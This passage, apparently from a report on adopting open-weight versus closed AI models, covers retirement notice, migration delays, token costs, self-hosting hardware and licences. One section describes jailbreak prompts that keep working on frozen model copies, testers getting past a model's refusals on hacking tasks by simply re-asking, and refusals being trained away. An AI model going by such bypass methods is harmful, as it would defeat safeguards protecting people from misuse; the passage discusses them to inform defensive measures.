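| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 21 months |

OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. It is giving only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, although that looks like a general model rather than a specialised one. An adopter that needs two months for testing would have no time to spare under Anthropic's 60-day notice period.

Customers who have fine-tuned a closed model lose more when it is shut down. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with their base model, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again at some point, but customers can't rely on that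 to keep an application running.

Many people don't replace a retired model in time. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days late.

Longer notice seems to reduce late changes. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of changes came late, compared with 13% after OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its programming interfaces. But OpenAI's change required customers to rewrite their software rather than change a model's name, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead.

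A late change doesn't always mean that users noticed a failure. When two people checked a sample by hand, they classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to working products and 45% as planned updates with no mention of a fault. The rest were mostly tidying up. GitHub also contains many hobby projects, so a hospital's software team might do better. But some failures were hard to notice, such as a program for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model disappeared.

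The median change added six lines of code to software that only sent prompts to a model, but 693 to software with a fine-tuned model, because the owner had to rebuild that model on a different base.

Snapshots have no such deadline. The adopter can upgrade in a quiet month, run the old and new models side by side, and go back to the old one if the new one falls short.

### Paying by the token

AISI paired each open model with an older closed model of similar ability and compared their costs on hacking tasks that both could solve every time.

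| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much as its closed counterpart, and V4 Pro about 2%. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, which can change. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla. Even if V4 Pro's whole bill rose by a factor of 4.6, it would cost about $1.29 per task, roughly a tenth of what Opus 4.5 cost.

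However, comparing open models only with expensive closed ones exaggerates the saving, because closed developers also sell small, cheap models. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that scored 51 points lower than V4 Pro on CAISI's capability scale. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more across the seven.

The best open models no longer have a clear price advantage either. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. Willison points out that GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same and Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much.

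### Running a large model privately

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per weight, so Moonshot must store most of them at low precision. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion weights at a time, which reduces computation. But the model may need any weight for the next token, so all of them have to stay in memory.

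An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3's weights would take 20 of them and leave very little room for the text the model is processing. Newer chips hold more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's page in Dell's catalogue, lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (2026) concludes that rather few organisations could run K3 at scale.

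At $2.60 per chip-hour, 20 H100s cost about $456,000 a year, whether they are busy or idle. Suppose a hospital uses K3.1 Pro to write discharge letters, with 5,000 tokens of notes going in and 1,000 tokens coming out for each one. At Moonshot's prices, each letter costs two cents, so $456,000 would pay for about 23 million letters. No hospital writes that many, so one that runs K3.1 Pro itself would be paying more in exchange for privacy and a permanent copy of the model.

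Smaller models are much cheaper to run privately. At one byte per weight, Qwen3-32B takes up 32 gigabytes and fits on a single H100, which costs about $23,000 a year at the same rate. Such a model may be enough for a task with a fixed standard.

Upgrading can also mean buying more hardware. Kimi K3 needs more memory than Kimi K2.5 because it has almost three times as many weights. Anyone who could run K3 had enough memory for K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with more post-training.

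### Licence limits

The leading open models' licences place few restrictions on most adopters who use a model only for their own work. DeepSeek's MIT licence has few conditions, and Moonshot requires a separate agreement for Kimi K3 only from large businesses that sell access to models.

The $20 million revenue threshold, as Willison quotes it, counts everything a company and its affiliates take in over any 12 months, including revenue from other businesses. A large hospital group that sold other clinics access to its adapted version of K3 could therefore need Moonshot's agreement from the first sale. The licence also covers modified versions, so training a fork doesn't remove the requirement.

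Licence terms can change from one release to the next. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only a requirement that very large products display the model's name. An adopter that plans to install every new release therefore has to read every new licence, while one that keeps an old snapshot can keep relying on its original terms.

Adopters used to lose very little by avoiding restrictive licences. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (May 2026) found that models with restricted licences were effectively no more capable than those with standard open-source ones. But Moonshot released K3 two months later, and by December a version of it was the leading open-weight model.

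### Flaws that stay in old copies

A fixed copy keeps its faults as well as its abilities. If someone finds a prompt that makes the model ignore its instructions, that prompt will keep working on every unmodified copy. Attackers can download the same weights and practise in private until they succeed. But the provider of a closed model can block the prompt or ban the accounts that use it.

An adopter that keeps a snapshot can still add protection around the model by filtering requests and answers, limiting which files an agent may open, and updating the software that runs the weights. These measures don't repair the model, and someone on the adopter's staff has to follow reports of new flaws to know what to filter. An adopter that saves money by freezing its model should set aside some of the savings for this work.

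Built-in refusals are weak protection. When V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers usually got past the refusal by asking again a few times. Anyone with the weights can also train refusals away, sometimes without meaning to.

For this reason, a fork's owner has to repeat its safety tests after every round of training, even if the new data looks harmless. A hospital that retrains its fork each quarter needs four rounds of safety tests a year, in addition to rebasing, while one that installs an unmodified release twice a year needs two.

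Adopters may also inherit the problem by downloading someone else's fork. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations reusing fine-tuned models from public sites without repeating the original safety training, often with incomplete information about how the supplier made them. The fork's name and description may make it look like a slightly improved version of a model the adopter already trusts, but the safety tests published for the original don't apply to it.

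### What adopters do

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

Developers were less likely to run open models in production than closed ones, with 51% of those using open models doing so, compared with 63% of those using closed models. The difference was largest at big companies, where 57% of professional developers using open models had them in production, compared with 73% of those using closed models.

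Poor model performance doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In Mozilla's results from the same survey, 17% of developers using open models complained about performance, while 27% mentioned the cost of infrastructure and 24% mentioned maintenance and updates. SlashData argues that money can't be the whole problem, because large companies are hardly more likely than small ones to put open models into production. However, this comparison can't rule out that large companies also have stricter rules about which models they allow.

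Some users have moved a lot of traffic to open models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably change models more readily than most organisations do.

How often adopters upgrade varies just as much. Most AI traffic in Vercel's data ran on models less than two months old, but Verint has had to replace its models roughly every 12 months, when its providers retired them. Even when they change models, adopters seldom leave their provider. Of the changes in Kim's study that named a new model, 8% were switches to a different company and another 16% added a second provider alongside the first.
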